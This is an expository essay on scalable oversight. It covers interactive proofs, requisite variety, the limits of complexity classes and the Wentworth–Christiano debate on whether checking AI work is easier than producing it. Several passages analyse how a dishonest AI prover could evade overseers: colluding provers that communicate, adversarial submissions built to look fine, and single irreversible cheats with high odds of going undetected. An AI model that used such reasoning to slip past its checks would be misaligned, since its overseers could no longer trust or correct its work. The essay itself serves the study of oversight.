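# AI tasks and actions that cannot be efficiently verified

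## What a verification protocol is and which objection it answers

The overseer of an AI system, whether a person, a committee or a weaker AI system, often has to approve work it could not have produced, such as a proof, a program, a contract or a plan of action. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. One hope is that checking work is easier than doing it. For example, a reader can follow in a week a proof that took ten years to find. Where checking is that much easier, a weaker party can supervise a stronger one without matching its abilities. But how much easier it is varies greatly by task, and some tasks have no known efficient check or cannot have one at all.

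Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the simple example of a developer training a language model to write long legal contracts. Each training label is a verdict on whether a contract is right, and that verdict depends on every passage of the document. Having a person read a whole contract closely to produce one label would cost far too much. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider an ordinary user who receives a long derivation, or an audit of a long schedule, from a language model. Reading the argument does not tell the user whether to accept its conclusion. Asking the model how it got there may not help either, because a model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached the answer. The user can still check the content of the argument, for example by questioning a premise or requesting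 a test to run.

### Provers and verifiers

Complexity theory, the part of computer science that studies how much work problems require, has a precise model of this situation. The verifier is the weaker party, human or machine, that decides whether to accept a claim or an action. The prover is the stronger party, here an AI system, that tries to convince the verifier. The verifier has no reason to trust the prover. A verification protocol is a set of rules for their exchange under which true claims can pass and false ones almost always fail, with little work for the verifier. The best-known kind is the interactive proof, in which the verifier asks the prover questions, often chosen at random, and then accepts or rejects.

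*On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2018) states the two defining properties of such a proof for a set S of true claims. Completeness means that an honest prover, one that follows the rules, can get the verifier to accept any claim in S. Soundness means that no prover, even one that adapts its false answers to the verifier's questions, can get the verifier to accept a claim outside S, except with negligible probability. A proof needs both properties, because a verifier could achieve perfect completeness by accepting every claim or perfect soundness by rejecting every claim. A single run can have a sizeable chance of error, because repeating the protocol reduces it. If the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/2 in one run, it accepts in all of twenty independent runs with probability below one in a million.

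Factoring is the usual example of a task with a verification asymmetry, meaning that its solutions take much less computation to check than to produce. Someone factoring 1,022,117 by trial division tries 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, and succeeds at the 169th, which is 1,009. Someone given the answer 1,009 × 1,013 can confirm it with one multiplication. The gap grows quickly with the size of the number. For a 600-digit product of two 300-digit primes, schoolbook multiplication takes about 90,000 products of single digits, which a computer finishes at once, whereas trial division would have to try roughly 10²⁹⁷ primes. Better methods exist, but no publicly known one factors a well-chosen number of that size on present computers. The check is complete, since anyone who has the factors can show them, and perfectly sound, since no wrong pair multiplies to the right product.

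A useful protocol has to keep the work low for both the verifier and the honest prover. If checking takes as much work as doing the job, the verifier might as well do the job itself. If only a prover with impossible powers could produce the evidence, true claims would never pass in practice, even if the protocol were complete in theory. Much of the early theory allowed such provers. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) requires the honest prover's running time to grow at most polynomially with the input length n, and the verifier's to grow almost linearly. One of its motivating cases is volunteer computing, in which a server hands out pieces of a large calculation to strangers' computers. A malicious volunteer might report that a stretch of radio-telescope data contains no signal when it does.

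The time limit applies only to the honest prover. The model would be much less useful for AI if it also limited dishonest provers' computing time, since an overseer may not know what the system it is checking can do.

 Goldwasser and colleagues require soundness against dishonest provers of any power whatever.

Goldreich calls protocols that meet both limits doubly efficient, and points out that they exist only for problems the verifier could solve alone in polynomial time. This can look like a defect, but the verifier still saves time, because checking the answer takes almost linear time while solving the problem can take time proportional to some higher power of n. For an input of a million items, that can be the difference between roughly a million steps and a trillion.

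Factoring meets only half of this standard. The verifier needs very little computation, but an honest prover needs an enormous amount, unless it made the number itself by multiplying two primes it already had. Cryptographers often rely on such secrets, but AI systems mostly work on problems that other people give them, so they usually lack them.

Some recent work tries to reduce the time that both prover and verifier need when the prover is an AI. Because a model is software, whoever controls the machine can save a snapshot of its state and restore it later. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes a protocol that uses this ability. An honest prover needs time proportional to that of the original computation. After a one-time preparation, the verifier needs time nearly proportional to the length of the input. The experimental evidence is so far limited to a preliminary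 trial on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

Human verifiers pose a further problem because people make mistakes even in simple checks, and Zhang and colleagues build this into their model. In their example, a conference organiser reviews the claim that a schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule must satisfy J requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least 1/J. This guarantee is weak. With 100 requirements and a single violation, the organiser needs about 300 independent random checks for a 95% chance of finding it, which is more work than checking every requirement once. Random checks help most when a false claim involves many violations.

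More checking makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but it also lowers completeness, the guaranteed probability that a true claim passes. In the model, this guarantee is the product, over all rounds, of the chance that the AI answers adequately and the person checks correctly. If that chance is 98% in each round, the guarantee falls to about 67% after twenty rounds.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

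The objection comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and organisms. In 1956 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published a theorem about regulators called the law of requisite variety. Variety means the number of distinct states something can take. Under this law, a regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes only as far as its own variety of responses allows.

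Ashby models regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance D determines the row, and the regulator R responds to that row by selecting a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome E. For a thermostat, the rows are kinds of weather, the columns are heater settings, and the outcomes are room temperatures. The regulator's goal is to keep the outcomes within a small set, ideally a single outcome.

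The theorem applies when no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, which means that no entry occurs twice in a column of the table. The number of different outcomes is then at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

Suppose there are 12 disturbances and 3 responses. Under any plan, the regulator must use at least one response for 4 or more disturbances. By the condition, those disturbances lead to different outcomes, so at least 4 outcomes remain. Sometimes the regulator can reach this minimum. For example, suppose the disturbances are numbered 0 to 11, the responses are 0, 4 and 8, and the outcome is the sum of the two, minus 12 if the sum is 12 or more. A regulator that answers 0–3 with 0, 4–7 with 8, and 8–11 with 4 leaves only the outcomes 0, 1, 2 and 3. It would need 12 responses to hold the outcome at a single value.

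The law also has a form for disturbances that are not equally likely:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

H stands for entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable, measured here in bits. For n equally likely values, it is log₂ n bits. H(D) is the uncertainty about which disturbance will come, H(R) the uncertainty about which response the regulator will make, and H(E) the uncertainty that remains in the outcome. With 12 equally likely disturbances and 3 equally frequent responses, H(D) is about 3.58 bits and H(R) about 1.58. The difference is 2 bits, the entropy of 4 equally likely outcomes, so the two forms agree.

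The proof is short. Ashby's condition becomes the requirement that, once the response is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance: H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), where the bar means "given". Then

H(D) ≤ H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E),

and moving H(R) to the other side gives the law.

No invention can overturn this result, because it concerns how entries are arranged in a table and does not depend on the properties of any machine. For the same reason, it applies only to tables that meet the condition. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called it a "limited tautology" and warned that people who treat it as an empirical truth may miss options when they design controllers. Buffering is one common exception. For example, thick walls keep a room at the same temperature through many kinds of weather before the heater does anything. *The Law of Requisite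 Variety*, a reference entry, accounts for buffering by subtracting a constant K from the right-hand side. In the counting form, if a single response can give the same outcome for up to 4 disturbances, the minimum number of outcomes in the example falls from 4 to 12/(4 × 3) = 1, and 3 responses may be enough for complete control.

### The objection, and the reply from verification

When an AI system is the disturbance and a human overseer is the regulator, the system can produce far more kinds of behaviour than the overseer has responses, so the overseer can't hold the outcomes within bounds. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) argues that the variety of AI agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with the number of agents, their tools and their autonomy, while human cognitive variety stays fixed, so unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". The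 paper proposes engineering, such as automated triage and summaries, that multiplies what each human can handle until human variety times this gain matches the agents' peak variety.

The mathematics in their statement supports less than the slogan claims. They require that H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), where A is the agents' behaviour and O is the oversight system. If H(A|O) is the standard conditional entropy, this inequality always holds, because the right-hand side is the information that A and O share, which can't exceed the information in either one. Even an overseer who does the same thing every day satisfies it, since both sides are then zero. A small H(O) does imply that much of the agents' behaviour stays unpredictable from the overseer's point of view. But concluding that oversight fails requires the further assumption that the overseer must absorb every difference in that behaviour.

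The reply is that an overseer only needs to tell acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. For example, an AI system might submit any of 12 proposals, 3 good and 9 harmful, to an overseer who can accept or refuse. If the overseer sorts them correctly, there are 4 possible outcomes: one of the 3 good proposals, or nothing. Ashby's bound would require at least 12/2 = 6 outcomes, but it doesn't apply here because refusal gives the same outcome for every proposal, which his condition rules out. The 4 outcomes are not a failure of control, since none is harmful. Factoring a large number has the same structure. There are astronomically many wrong answers, but a verifier who can multiply can refuse them all with the same response.

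This reply seems correct but incomplete, because it mostly shifts the burden to deciding what to accept. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) separates two things that a controller needs: enough different actions, and enough internal states to tell situations apart. Verification needs very few actions, but the overseer must still correctly distinguish what to accept from what to refuse. Ashby's law covers the number of distinctions a controller must draw, but not the work of drawing them. Checking a proposed factorization takes one multiplication. Checking a legal contract may take a full reading by an expert, and some claims can't be checked with any feasible amount of work. The reply also assumes that refusal is harmless, but when an AI system runs a power grid, doing nothing can cause an accident.

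Having a response available is also different from using it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do in operation, and holds that only effective variety counts towards Ashby's requirement. It describes a promotion that Starbucks Korea ran in May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many Koreans read as mockery of the country's democracy movement. A generative AI tool had allegedly produced the slogan. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process, and each could have refused. But some signed off without opening the attachments, and staff reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval, so the approvers' power to refuse had no effect on it.

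### What the reply needs

For verification to answer the objection on a given task, four things have to be in place:

1. A definite claim. "This schedule has no conflicts" is true or false, while "this is a good schedule" may be neither until someone says what good means. Zhang and colleagues restrict their guarantees to statements with a definite truth value. The claim must also cover what the system will actually do, which an approval of an earlier draft does not.
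2. A fact that settles the claim, independent of the judge's opinion. The product of two numbers is such a fact. In the contract example, human judgement itself sets the standard of correctness. Chen and colleagues model that judgement as an oracle, a source of answers that the parties can query but not inspect, and classical interactive proofs do not carry over to computations that use one.
3. Evidence that an honest prover can produce and the verifier can afford to check. A system may be right and have no way to show it at reasonable cost, or it may supply a complete argument that nobody has time to read.
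4. An answer that arrives before the harm. Chin and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year: however powerful the heater, the room will not stay warm. A check that would expose a bad action only after its effects are irreversible gives the overseer nothing to refuse.

The rest of the text covers how each of these can be missing, starting with the limits of interactive proofs, and whether the objection from requisite variety then applies again.

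## Problems beyond the reach of interactive proofs

Complexity theorists have worked out which claims a weak verifier can check under several sets of rules. Their verifier runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length, while the prover usually has unlimited computing power. So if no sound protocol lets such a prover convince the verifier of a true claim, none lets an AI system do so either.

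The simplest protocol is a written proof, which the verifier reads without asking the prover anything. The class NP consists of the problems whose true claims all have written proofs that a polynomial-time verifier can check. *MIP∗=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of colouring the points of a graph (a network of points joined by lines) with three colours, so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A prover who has found a colouring can write it down, and the verifier checks each line once. Written proofs work less well for claims that something doesn't exist. To show that a graph has no such colouring, a prover may have to go through every possible colouring, and nobody knows a kind of short proof that would work for every graph.

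### Questioning one prover

A verifier can check more claims if it can ask random questions. Suppose a prover claims that two graphs differ in structure, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. In the protocol that Ji and colleagues describe, the verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles its labels, sends the result to the prover and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they have the same structure, the shuffled graph gives no information about which one the verifier picked, so any prover can only guess and will be right half the time. Repeating the test many times will almost certainly expose a false claim.

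The class of problems with one-prover protocols of this kind is called IP. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that IP equals PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) notes that PSPACE includes perfect play in any competitive game of polynomial length, and the simulation of a physical process for exponentially many steps, provided its state stays small. The paper also proves that a debate between two AI systems before a polynomial-time judge can solve the same class of problems if both sides play perfectly.

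A verifier interacting with a single prover cannot check claims for problems outside PSPACE. A computer with polynomial memory can go through every possible exchange one at a time, reusing the same memory, to calculate the highest probability with which any prover could make the verifier accept. The computer can then use that probability to decide whether the claim is true without a prover.

### The sumcheck protocol

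The method behind Shamir's theorem is the sumcheck protocol, which proves exactly how many assignments satisfy a formula. For example, the formula "x OR y" has 3 satisfying assignments, because 3 of the 4 ways to set x and y to true or false make it true. A prover could list these assignments to show that there are at least 3, but for a long formula, such a list would not show that there are no others.

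1. Both parties replace the formula with the polynomial g(x, y) = x + y − xy. With 1 for true and 0 for false, g is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The claim becomes g(0,0) + g(0,1) + g(1,0) + g(1,1) = 3. They do all arithmetic modulo a prime, here 101, so x and y can now take 101 values instead of 2.
2. The prover adds up over y only, leaving x as a variable X, and sends the result: g(X,0) + g(X,1) = X + 1. The verifier checks that the values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the claimed total: 1 + 2 = 3.
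3. The verifier picks a random value for X, say 5. Putting 5 into X + 1 gives 6, so the prover now has to defend the claim that g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 6.
4. The prover sends g(5,Y) = 5 − 4Y. The verifier checks the values at 0 and 1: 5 + 1 = 6.
5. The verifier picks a random value for Y, say 7. The prover's polynomial gives 5 − 28 = −23. The verifier then works out g(5,7) = 5 + 7 − 35 = −23 directly. The two agree, and the verifier accepts.

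Now suppose a dishonest prover claims 4 assignments. The verifier accepts only a straight line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so the prover can't send the true line, X + 1. It might send 2X + 1 instead, since 1 + 3 = 4. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these meet at X = 0. When the verifier picks 5, the prover must defend the claim that g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 11, although the true value is 6. To do so, it has to send a second false line, which meets the true line for that round in at most one point. The final check fails unless one of the two random values is a meeting point, so a false claim passes with probability at most 2/101.

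The protocol saves no work with two variables, since the verifier could try all 4 assignments. With 300 variables, it lets the verifier use 300 rounds instead of trying about 2 × 10⁹⁰ assignments. The messages are then polynomials of higher degree, and two different polynomials can agree at more points. But the verifier also uses a prime larger than the number of assignments, so it will still almost certainly catch a lie.

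The obvious way for the prover to compute the first message is to add up g over all the assignments, which no physical computer could do for 300 variables. Run this way, the protocol is far from doubly efficient. Shamir's proof also depends on turning the whole computation into a polynomial, which can fail when the computation consults an oracle such as a human judge.

### Questioning two provers

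A verifier gains further power by questioning two provers who can't communicate with each other. Ji and colleagues give an example in which the provers claim that some division of a graph's points into two groups separates at least 90% of its lines. If the claim is false, no division separates more than 60%. The verifier picks a random line and sends each prover one of its two endpoints, chosen at random. Each prover answers with a group, 0 or 1. The answers must match if the provers received the same point and differ if they received opposite ends. Honest provers pass at least 95% of the time and dishonest ones at most 90%, and repeating the test widens the gap. A single prover who saw both questions could always pass by fitting one answer to the other.

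The verifier asks about only two points, whatever the size of the graph. In a graph with 2¹⁰⁰ points, each point's name is only 100 bits long, so the verifier can still check the claim if a short program describes the graph. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1991 that two-prover protocols can verify exactly the problems in NEXP, the class of problems whose true claims have exponentially long proofs that can be checked in exponential time. This result is written MIP = NEXP, where MIP stands for "multi-prover interactive proof".

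The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, so they can be two copies of one AI system. But the overseer has to make sure they can't exchange messages while answering, because the theorem's guarantee doesn't hold if they can.

Provers that share entangled particles might be able to cheat in protocols that hold against ordinary provers. Entanglement is a quantum connection between distant particles that carries no messages but lets two parties coordinate better than any shared plan would. In a standard game, two players each receive a random bit, each reply with a bit, and win if their replies differ exactly when both received a 1. Players with a shared plan win at most 75% of the time, while players with entangled particles can win about 85%. However, entanglement also lets a verifier set harder tests that only entangled provers can pass.

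Ji and colleagues proved that MIP*, the class of problems with protocols for entangled provers, equals RE, the class of problems whose "yes" answers some program can confirm in finite time. RE contains the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. For each program, they construct a game that entangled provers can win with certainty if the program stops, and at most half the time if it doesn't. The construction uses compression, which turns a game that tests whether the program stops within 2ⁿ steps into one whose verifier does about as much work as a test for n steps would need. Applying compression to its own output removes the time limit. The verifier's work stays small however long the program runs, but the provers need ever larger entangled states. No one could build such provers, so the theorem matters here mainly as an upper limit on what these protocols can verify.

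### Problems with no protocol

The hierarchy theorems prove that some problems lie outside each of these classes, by showing that more memory or more time makes more problems solvable. For memory, the argument uses a program D that takes the text of another program as its input. D runs that program on the program's own text, within an exponential memory limit, and gives the opposite answer. Any program that uses only polynomial memory fits within the limit once its text is long enough, and blank lines can be added to lengthen it. D therefore gives a different answer from that program on at least one input. So no polynomial-memory program solves the problem that D solves, and PSPACE is strictly smaller than EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory.

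The hardest problems in EXPSPACE are called EXPSPACE-complete, because every other problem in the class translates efficiently into each of them. If one of them had a one-prover protocol, all of EXPSPACE would have one and would lie inside PSPACE, which the hierarchy theorem rules out. Two examples are:

- **Equivalence of regular expressions with squaring.** A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings, and squaring means "this, twice in a row". Thirty squarings inside one another turn a single letter into a string of about a billion letters. The problem is to decide whether two patterns describe the same set.
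- **Polynomial ideal membership.** The problem is to decide whether one polynomial is a sum of multiples of some others. For instance, x³ − x is a multiple of x² − 1, with multiplier x. In general a prover could show the multipliers, but with many variables their degree can be doubly exponential in the size of the question, so the verifier could never read them.

The same argument applies to two ordinary provers, using the larger classes NEXP and NEEXP. NEEXP is like NEXP, but its proofs can be doubly exponentially long. The nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem implies that NEXP is strictly smaller than NEEXP, so no NEEXP-complete problem has a protocol with any number of ordinary provers. One such problem is to decide whether copies of some given tiles, starting from a fixed first few, can cover a square board of side 2^(2ⁿ) with matching edges. For n = 9, each side is more than 10¹⁵⁴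 tiles long. Entangled provers could still convince the verifier, because a computer with enough time can solve the problem and RE contains all such problems.

Entangled provers also cannot prove, in general, that a program never stops. If any kind of protocol described so far could verify this claim, a computer could confirm that a program never stops by searching through the provers' possible strategies until it found a winning one. Running that search alongside the program would eventually reveal whether the program stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer can determine this for every program. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to nearly every question about what programs do.

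Lin (2025) proved in *MIPco=coRE* that non-halting does have a protocol if the provers share entanglement under a more permissive definition, the commuting-operator model. For some programs, these provers would need correlations that no finite-dimensional quantum system can approximate, so this one exception does not help in practice.

All of these limits apply to protocols that must work for every instance. But many individual instances are easy to verify. For example, a program consisting of one endless loop clearly never stops.

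### Unproved limits and the refutations of 2026

Researchers expect NP, PSPACE and NEXP to be three different classes, but nobody has proved that NP differs from PSPACE or that PSPACE differs from NEXP. If PSPACE equals NEXP, a second prover adds nothing to the first. Nobody has even ruled out that P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, equals PSPACE, in which case the verifier could settle every PSPACE question without a prover. Nobody knows whether NEXP is smaller than EXPSPACE either, so two ordinary provers might be able to handle ideal membership.

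Separating PSPACE from NEXP is difficult, since a proof would also imply, by a short argument, that NC ≠ NP. NC is the class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very fast. *Unitary complexity in polynomial space* (2026) still treats a proof of NC ≠ NP as a future breakthrough.

Where proofs were missing, researchers often assumed a limit and derived others from it. In October 2026, AI systems refuted three of the best-known assumptions. The textbook method for checking whether any three of n numbers add up to zero takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis held that no algorithm could lower the exponent. The all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis made the same claim about finding the distances between all points of a network, which takes about n³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives algorithms with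 exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude found the algorithm behind both and verified the paper's main results in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step. For a million numbers, the new exponent by itself cuts the step count for 3SUM by only about 1%.

The third was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables so that a list of conditions on at most three variables each all hold, and it stated that the time needed grows at least as fast as 2^(εn) for some constant ε above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in late October. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain, the new algorithms need time

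2^O(n log log n / √log n),

and this exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. It still grows much too fast for polynomial time, and Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, notes that the question of P and NP remains open. In practice nothing changes yet. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that even his improved version of Anthropic's algorithm starts to beat the best older methods on general 3-SAT only at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

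The OpenAI result is also a case of checking by a weaker party. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that OpenAI verified the proof in Lean and asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead an outside review. He recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999. Lean could establish that the theorem was true long before anyone could understand why. Impagliazzo called the first version of the proof completely unreadable, and the team wrote a clearer one before publication.

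Many other limits depended on these assumptions through reductions, which translate one problem into another. Researchers had shown that a fast algorithm for finding triangles in certain sparse networks would give fast algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths, and they took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. When Claude found a faster algorithm for a version of the triangle problem, the same reductions gave faster algorithms for 3SUM, shortest paths and many related problems.

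Checking that a claimed triple of numbers adds up to zero takes two additions, but confirming without help that no such triple exists requires solving the problem. The 3SUM hypothesis gave a conjectured lower bound on the time this takes, and that bound turned out to be slightly too high, so an overseer should treat limits of this kind as provisional.

Brunner and colleagues replace the refuted hypothesis with an older, more cautious one from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which excludes only running times of 2^(L^(1−ε)) for inputs of length L. Most of the limits derived from the refuted hypothesis then still hold, with slightly smaller exponents. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover and independent set among the problems that can now be solved faster, but finds no such speedup for several problems whose solution must form a connected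 whole. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) derives limits from a different unproved assumption.

The hierarchy theorems, by contrast, don't depend on any assumption about which problems are hard. Program D gives a different answer from every polynomial-memory program on at least one input, including programs nobody has written yet, so no new algorithm can compute D's answers in polynomial memory. Even if P equals PSPACE, EXPSPACE-complete problems have no one-prover protocol.

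AI systems have begun to prove limits as well. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound for computing the permanent, a quantity defined for any square table of numbers. For an n × n table, the computation takes at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) additions and multiplications, which is more than any polynomial. A day later OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson writes that he had never expected any lower bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Some separations that are still open may be settled soon.

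### When the ceilings matter

An AI system is a computer of limited size and speed, so neither it nor its overseer can solve EXPSPACE-complete problems in general. Irving and colleagues call their PSPACE result an analogy because they don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The limits on interactive proofs might therefore seem not to matter to an overseer, since they only rule out proofs of answers that nobody has.

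Complexity classes describe a problem's hardest instances, so a trained system may still do well on the instances that come up in practice, using a method that nobody can vouch for. A protocol for delegated computation can confirm that the system ran its network correctly on a given input, but not that the output is true. To confirm that, the overseer would need evidence about the problem itself. If the problem is within reach of interactive proofs, such evidence always exists in principle, though a prover of limited power may be unable to find it. If the problem is beyond their reach, the evidence may not exist in any form the overseer could check.

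Planning is a good test because overseers will often have to judge plans. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step, an agent takes an action with partly random effects, gets imperfect information about the state of the world, and receives a reward. The number of steps is called the horizon. A maintenance robot faces this kind of problem when it has to decide from unreliable gauges whether to shut down a pump.

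Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that, for one agent with partial observations, deciding whether a plan with at least a given average reward exists is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is no longer than the number of states. Bernstein and colleagues showed that the problem becomes NEXP-complete with two or more agents that each see only their own observations. A joint plan serves as the proof, but it is exponentially long because it must fix in advance what each agent will do after every series of observations. With 10 possible observations at each of 30 steps, there are 10³⁰ series. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that without a limit on the horizon, no algorithm can decide in general whether some plan reaches its goal with more than a given probability.

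The theorems on interactive proofs then show which claims have protocols. The target value is v, and beating it means getting a higher average reward than v or, for an unlimited horizon, a higher probability of reaching the goal.

| Planning problem | "Some plan beats v" | "No plan beats v" |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, finite horizon | One prover | One prover |
| Several agents, finite horizon | Two separated provers | Two entangled provers; nobody knows whether ordinary ones suffice |
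| One agent, unlimited horizon | Two entangled provers | No protocol of these kinds |

The bottom right cell is the non-halting problem in another form. If a plan beats v, a finite number of steps is enough to confirm it, but if no plan does, there may be no finite evidence of that.

Overseers seldom need a claim that strong. They usually want to know whether a plan is good enough, which is much easier to check if they have a model of the world that they trust. Suppose the plan is a program that chooses each action quickly, and outcomes are scored from 0 to 1. The overseer can run the plan in simulation many times and average the scores. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 independent runs put the average within 0.01 of the plan's expected score with 99% confidence. This number doesn't depend on how many states the world has or how the AI system found the plan. The overseer needs nothing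 from the system except the plan.

Sampling does not help verify a claim that no better plan exists. An AI system makes this kind of claim whenever it calls its proposal the safest option available. The overseer can ask a rival system for a better plan, as in the debates Irving and colleagues describe, where one side responds to a suggested holiday destination by naming a better one. If the rival offers nothing, the overseer learns only that this rival found no better plan, and one may still exist. In most cases, it's probably wiser to set a standard in advance and check whether the plan meets it.

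An average score is a poor standard for detecting rare disasters. A plan that causes a disaster in one of every million runs would get through 26,500 simulations without one about 97% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, the overseer would need about three million simulated runs with no disasters, using a model that represents those disasters accurately.

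## Claims that no flaw exists anywhere

The claim that no better plan exists is universal because it covers every plan anyone could propose. An existential claim, that some case exists, can be proved with one example. Much of what an overseer wants to know about an AI system's work is universal, such as whether code has no security holes, a plan contains no hidden harmful steps, or a program never deletes a customer's files.

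Each claim is false if even one flaw exists. Someone who thinks the code has a security hole can produce an input that lets an attacker in, and the overseer can try it on a spare copy. Someone who thinks the program deletes files can likewise produce an input that makes it do so. Someone who thinks the plan is harmful can point to a step and explain the harm it would do, though checking that explanation takes more judgement. But no example can establish that the code, the plan or the program is free of flaws, because even a thousand harmless cases are weak evidence about the cases nobody has tried.

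A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. Random testing finds common failures, but a dishonest programmer can make the code misbehave on one secret input, which random tests will practically never hit. In a plan, harm can come from a combination of steps that are each harmless alone, and a 40-step plan has about a trillion combinations.

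If code runs quickly and its inputs have a fixed length, "this code has a flaw" is an NP claim, because an input that triggers the flaw is a short written proof, and "this code has no flaw" is a coNP claim, meaning that its negation is in NP. Most researchers expect that some true coNP claims have no short written proof. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check these claims by questioning a prover, but in general the prover needs enormous computing power.

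### Rice's theorem

If a program accepts inputs of any length, or can run forever, no amount of testing can show that it has no flaws. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either all programs have or none do. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", which a simple search can determine.

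If a tester could always tell whether a program ever deletes a file, it could also solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. For any program M, one can write a second program that runs M without access to any files and then deletes a file. The second program deletes a file exactly when M halts, so the tester's answer would show whether M halts.

Rice's theorem therefore rules out a test that works on all programs, always gives an answer and is never wrong. It still allows a test that sometimes answers "don't know", a test that rejects some harmless programs to be safe, and a proof about one particular program. Suppose a program sets a counter to 0, adds 2 to it over and over, and deletes a file if the counter is ever odd. Nobody could finish testing this program, but there is a short proof that it never deletes the file: 0 is even, and adding 2 to an even number gives an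 even number.

In any sound proof system, some harmless programs have no proof that they are harmless. If they all had one, an overseer could decide whether any program is harmless by running it while searching for a proof, which Rice's theorem rules out. An overseer who accepts only proven programs must therefore reject some harmless ones.

### The exchange between Wentworth and Christiano

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment theorist John Wentworth uses the halting problem to challenge the idea that checking is easier than doing. He argues that people get this idea from problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. By contrast, anyone can write a program that halts, but no method can check, for every program, whether it halts.

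Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed AI safety via debate, replied that an overseer doesn't have to decide every case. An overseer who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, and gets one that exceeds six inches by a millionth of an inch, can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, if the overseer asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, they can ask for a different program.

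This seems a good answer to the halting example, which compares writing one program that the author chooses with judging any program that anyone might submit. Vanessa Kosoy made a related point in the same thread. For a fixed yes-or-no problem, if we can choose what counts as a proof, checking is never harder than finding, because the checker can ignore the proof and solve the problem itself. But Christiano's policy refuses some good work, and it is safe only if the work that looks obviously fine really is fine.

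Wentworth answered that an adversary would search for cases that look fine but are not, and that these would fool both the overseer and any formal test. Sending work back can help an adversary by giving it more attempts. If each bad submission has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 63%. An overseer should therefore treat repeated rejections as evidence against the system.

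Wentworth also said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. Christiano granted that checking arbitrary software for security is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can concentrate on one spot while the defender has to cover everything. But he thought delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching a cheat. This is plausible for work that a system does many times. If an overseer has a 20% chance of catching each cheat, a system that cheats 20 times goes undetected only about 1% of the time, but a system that cheats once, in a single irreversible action, goes undetected 80% of the time.

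Christiano's other answer was to have a second AI look for flaws, since confirming a correct report of a security hole is usually much easier than finding the hole. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike also argues that judging whether a reported bug is real takes much less work than finding it in a large body of code.

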